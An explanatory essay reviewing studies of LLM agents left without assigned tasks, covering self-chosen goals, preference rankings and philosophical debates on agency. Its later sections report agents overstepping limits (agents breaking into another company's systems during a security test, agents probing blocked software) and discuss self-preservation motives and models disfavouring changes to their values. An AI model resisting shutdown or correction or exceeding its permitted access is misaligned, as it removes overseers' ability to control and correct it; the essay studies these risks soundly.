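In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In each run the agent proposed its own task, wrote and ran code to solve it, and stored a summary in a file, which was its only memory of earlier runs.

Left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and several programs that check for square or perfect numbers. It solved these tasks well, but they are standard beginner exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to Qwen's training text. They add that probably nobody had trained the model to propose tasks. Inria's team, by contrast, designed IMAGINE to make up goals.

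Much of the repetition came from poor notes. The agent sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the answer without the question, and then set itself the same task again. Its tasks varied most when its instructions encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. The agent looked through the files around it only if its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Nachkov and colleagues describe these behaviours but don't count them, so we don't know how common each one was.

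### Ten cycles with nothing to do

For *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six larger models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each new cycle started from what the agent had written at the end of the previous one. The agent could keep notes and message a human operator, who spoke only when asked, but it could not run code. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds.

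| Model | Built something | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 chose to study ant colonies. Some computer programs find short routes by imitating the scent trails that ants leave on good paths, and o3 proposed adding a second scent that would repel ants from bad ones. It worked out equations for a case with two paths, wrote a test program and found four bugs by tracing it step by step. Researchers had published a similar idea, "anti-pheromone", in 2002, so o3 may have recalled it. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes, then planned a new test with a less specific prediction.

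Szeider concludes that the models have stable tendencies. But he ran each model only three times, and he set most of them to choose their words with little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike. Grok 4 still produced one run of each kind with the randomness set to zero.

The instructions told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but they also said that it existed in cycles and that its purpose was "continuous exploration". Each agent had read only a page about its own unusual existence, so that was an obvious subject for it to write about.

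### The same model with something else to read

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as proposals for a city budget or a hospital's staffing tables. Each folder contained unfinished work, such as a review awaiting a decision, and nothing in it changed unless the agent changed it. Claude Sonnet 4 had studied itself in all three of Szeider's runs, but here it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped.

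Three of the prompts left the choice open: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The table compares them with two more specific prompts. Its middle row covers only nine of the models.

| Prompt | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| The three open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
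| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| A request for a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

In about 80% of the open runs, the agent had written no file when it ran out of turns or time. Across all the runs, agents spent over a quarter of their turns re-reading files. The records didn't make much difference, since the same models produced something in 16.0% of runs in a nearly empty folder. Some of the inactive agents may have been deferring to the user. In about a third of the open runs with records, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the program gave it no way to ask for one.

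Frequent output did not show that an agent had a purpose. The small model Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its open runs, but in about half of them it wrote only filler, such as "hello world".

Most of the ten models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. When prompted to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a somewhat newer model, worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the nine models in the middle row. It also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, but it would be unwise to assume that stronger models will also do little.

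### Game of Life and inbox zero

The experiments with later models are less controlled. In an informal blog post, *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) describes giving Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex a clean computer and telling them to decide for themselves what to do. Over 42 rounds, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die, and Codex built a to-do list app. Ou restarted the experiment from scratch several times, and each agent chose the same subject every time. Both programs ended up too tangled to maintain.

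When Ou asked Claude to spend about 20% of its effort exploring and the rest improving what it had, Claude went deeper into the mathematics of the grids it was working on. Without this advice, it had kept adding shallow features.

The research project AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work on goals for weeks at a time. The organisers occasionally let the models choose their own goals. In December 2025, according to AI Digest (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 set out to empty their inboxes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the village's activity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, so it may contain errors. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports another choice, a bot that fetches NASA's picture of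 the day.

The split between OpenAI's models and Claude resembles the one Szeider found, although the set-up was different and most of the models were newer. This resemblance is better evidence of stable tendencies than his three runs per model. However, the agents' choice was not always entirely free. In October 2025 AI Digest asked them not to spend their week tracking supposed bugs, because some had been doing this a lot and these bugs were the results of the agents' own mistakes.

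### When a chosen task is not the agent's own

In all these experiments, the agents chose a task because they were instructed to. In February 2026, AI Digest (2026) told its agents that their old goal, getting a park cleaned, was over and that their new goal was to pick a goal. The goal an agent picked could still be its own idea, but the instructions may have suggested it. *Autoreflection* (2026) attributes the contemplative tone of some agents to OpenClaw, the program that runs them, because OpenClaw encourages them to reflect.

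Instructions can also suppress initiative. According to *OpenLife* (2026), OpenClaw's default instructions included "You have no independent goals", and six agents running on it started little by themselves. Changes to the set-up made them more active, but they still did not stay active on their own. So to find out what a model would choose, researchers have to compare many wordings, including some that don't mention freedom, exploration or the agent itself.

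A task can also come from training text. To-do apps and prime-number checkers are common in programming tutorials, so an agent may write one simply because such programs usually come next in similar text. The Game of Life is a less common exercise, and Ou suspects that training gave Claude a preference for such systems. But every fresh copy of Claude chose the Game of Life, so the preference came with the model and not from anything one copy had learned for itself.

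Some tasks that agents choose for themselves still serve a goal they were given. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chooses its own task from built-in routines for checking and improving the system, but it doesn't set the purpose that the task serves.

Finally, an agent may drop a goal as soon as its context changes. When a user asked Nachkov's agent for more original tasks, it complied in the next run, but it didn't write the request down and soon lost it. In its review of 2025, AI Village reports that o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, which GPT-5.2 did not do. This was more likely confusion than independence, because o3 also imagined that it had a phone or a budget. A better test would be to interrupt an agent with an unrelated job, leave its notes in place, and see whether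 it returns to its chosen task.

### Preferences that form a ranking

An agent would be more likely to return to a goal if it had stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models for such preferences. The models chose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B", from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order.

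They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, P is Φ(1), or 84%. The better these values predict the answers, the closer the model is to having a single ranking of all 500 outcomes.

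A model's preferences cannot be ranked if it prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Random answers would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that language models have acquired value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow.

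There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Someone who cares equally about two strangers, but has to name one, might always name the one whose country comes first in the alphabet. Her answers would never form a cycle, but the ranking would reflect her tie-breaking rule, not her values. Such tie-breaking could affect the study's result that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly, and they treat the ranking as better evidence, but the denial could equally be more accurate. Letting the model answer "equally good" would help show which is right.

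Models' reports about themselves can also depend on irrelevant wording. In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models an impossible task and had them rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used a tool that was described as restoring their equilibrium but did nothing. Mazeika and colleagues reduced one such problem by swapping the order of the options, but a preference could still depend on how they phrased an outcome.

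An agent can rank its options consistently without acting on that ranking. In the open runs of the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare across prompts, the agent mentioned some of the unfinished business 72% of the time but worked on it only 4.3% of the time.

### Needs, uses and the functionalist reply

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that better models of the same kind would not solve this problem. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from what it finds around it, or it dies, so some things are good or bad for the organism itself. How it can use an object depends on its needs and situation. A mug can hold coffee, pens or a seedling, weigh down papers or trap a spider, and nobody could complete the list, because the next use may arise in a situation nobody has met. They concluded that an algorithm can't find such new uses, and that programs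 therefore can't choose goals the way organisms do.

The part about needs describes current agents well. Codex keeps running whether or not its to-do app works, as long as someone pays for the computer. *OpenLife* similarly attributes its agents' lack of initiative to having almost no way to earn anything from the outside world. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would have a need closer to hunger.

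Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of or how it arose. They would reply that needs explain where goals came from, but not what makes something a goal now. On this view, an agent has a goal if it picks actions because they lead to a result, tries another route when one fails, and stops when it succeeds. It doesn't matter whether evolution, a parent or a training process put the goal there. People also pursue goals that work against their survival, as hunger strikers do, so a goal can guide behaviour without helping the person survive.

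van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, likewise propose a test of agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. What an agent does must depend on its own history, its abilities and its surroundings, and its actions must change these in turn. A cat passes because it can learn to enjoy pushing glasses off tables, but shedding hair is not up to the cat. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, although adding memory and tools might make them so. Claude's first choice of the Game of Life fares badly on this test, because every copy made it. Its work in round 42 does better, since it depended on what that particular agent had built in the first 41.

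The argument about uses seems weaker than the one about needs. Nobody can list every position AlphaZero might reach, but the program doesn't need a list because it can generate positions. A robot could likewise discover by trial that a mug can trap spiders. A defender of the argument can reply that someone first had to make trapping spiders count as a success, but that reply is about needs.

Needs may not require biology. In *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, Gabora and Bach (2024) suggest that an AI system could form a self from a self-sustaining network, whose parts help to produce one another. They treat self-maintenance as something to build rather than as an obstacle, but this is so far a proposal.

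### Where the agent ends

Sarkar (2026) argues in *The Tao of Agency* that defining the self to which goals belong is a deeper problem for an autotelic agent than producing the goals. The agent has to define this self first, and there are many valid ways to do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains part of the difficulty. A real agent is made of the same kind of parts as its environment and has no fixed channels between itself and the world.

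For Nachkov's agent, the self could be the language model, the model with its notes, or the whole folder, including the program that ran it. "Improve yourself" could therefore mean retraining the model, keeping better notes or editing the program. The agent could find the program's code and answer questions about "the agent" described in it, but it failed when asked the same kind of question about itself. It still proposed and solved tasks, so an agent can choose a task without recognising itself, at least for simple tasks such as writing a leap-year checker. Sarkar's argument applies better to goals that concern the agent's own future, such as learning the cello.

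### Foreseeing harm and forming unwanted goals

An agent that can represent states that have never existed could avoid some harms without having to cause them first. Glukhov's kitchen robot, rewarded only for cleanliness, might get rid of the children. A trial-and-error learner would have to get rid of them before it could learn that doing so was bad. A robot that could imagine the kitchen without them could reject the plan in advance, but only if its standards covered more than cleanliness.

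The same foresight helps an agent find new ways to reach a goal, including ways that nobody wants it to use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes the thesis that agents with very different goals are likely to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, because an agent that no longer exists can't achieve anything. If so, an assigned goal is enough to produce unwanted ones. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, although nobody had assigned them that goal.

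*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that an AI system without a continuous model of itself has no illusion of a permanent self to protect. That might remove one motive for resisting shutdown, but the agent would still have an instrumental motive if it predicted that its task would fail if someone switched it off.

The experiments without tasks found little of this behaviour. None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities or tried to continue after a session ended, though they could do little except write notes and messages. Kozachek and Srivastava counted turns in which agents tested their limits, mostly by trying to use blocked software. Under the open prompts, agents averaged 0.87 such turns per run in the nearly empty folder and 0.34 in the folders of records. An agent may therefore behave less well when it has little to read.

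When Mazeika and colleagues measured the stated preferences of language models, larger models ranked outcomes lower if AI systems gained power through force, which is reassuring. Larger models also ranked outcomes lower if their own values would change a lot, which could make them harder to correct. The researchers add that this does not show that present models resist such changes.

For now, operators can limit what an agent may do with a goal it has chosen. The policy for *GenericAgent*'s night shift allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, but ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. Kozachek and Srivastava's university went further and chose Mistral-Small, one of the least productive models in their test, to advise applicants, partly because none of its files contradicted the records. Without a task, this model tends to state that it needs an instruction.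 The drawback is that such an assistant may detect an overdue review and do nothing about it because nobody has asked.
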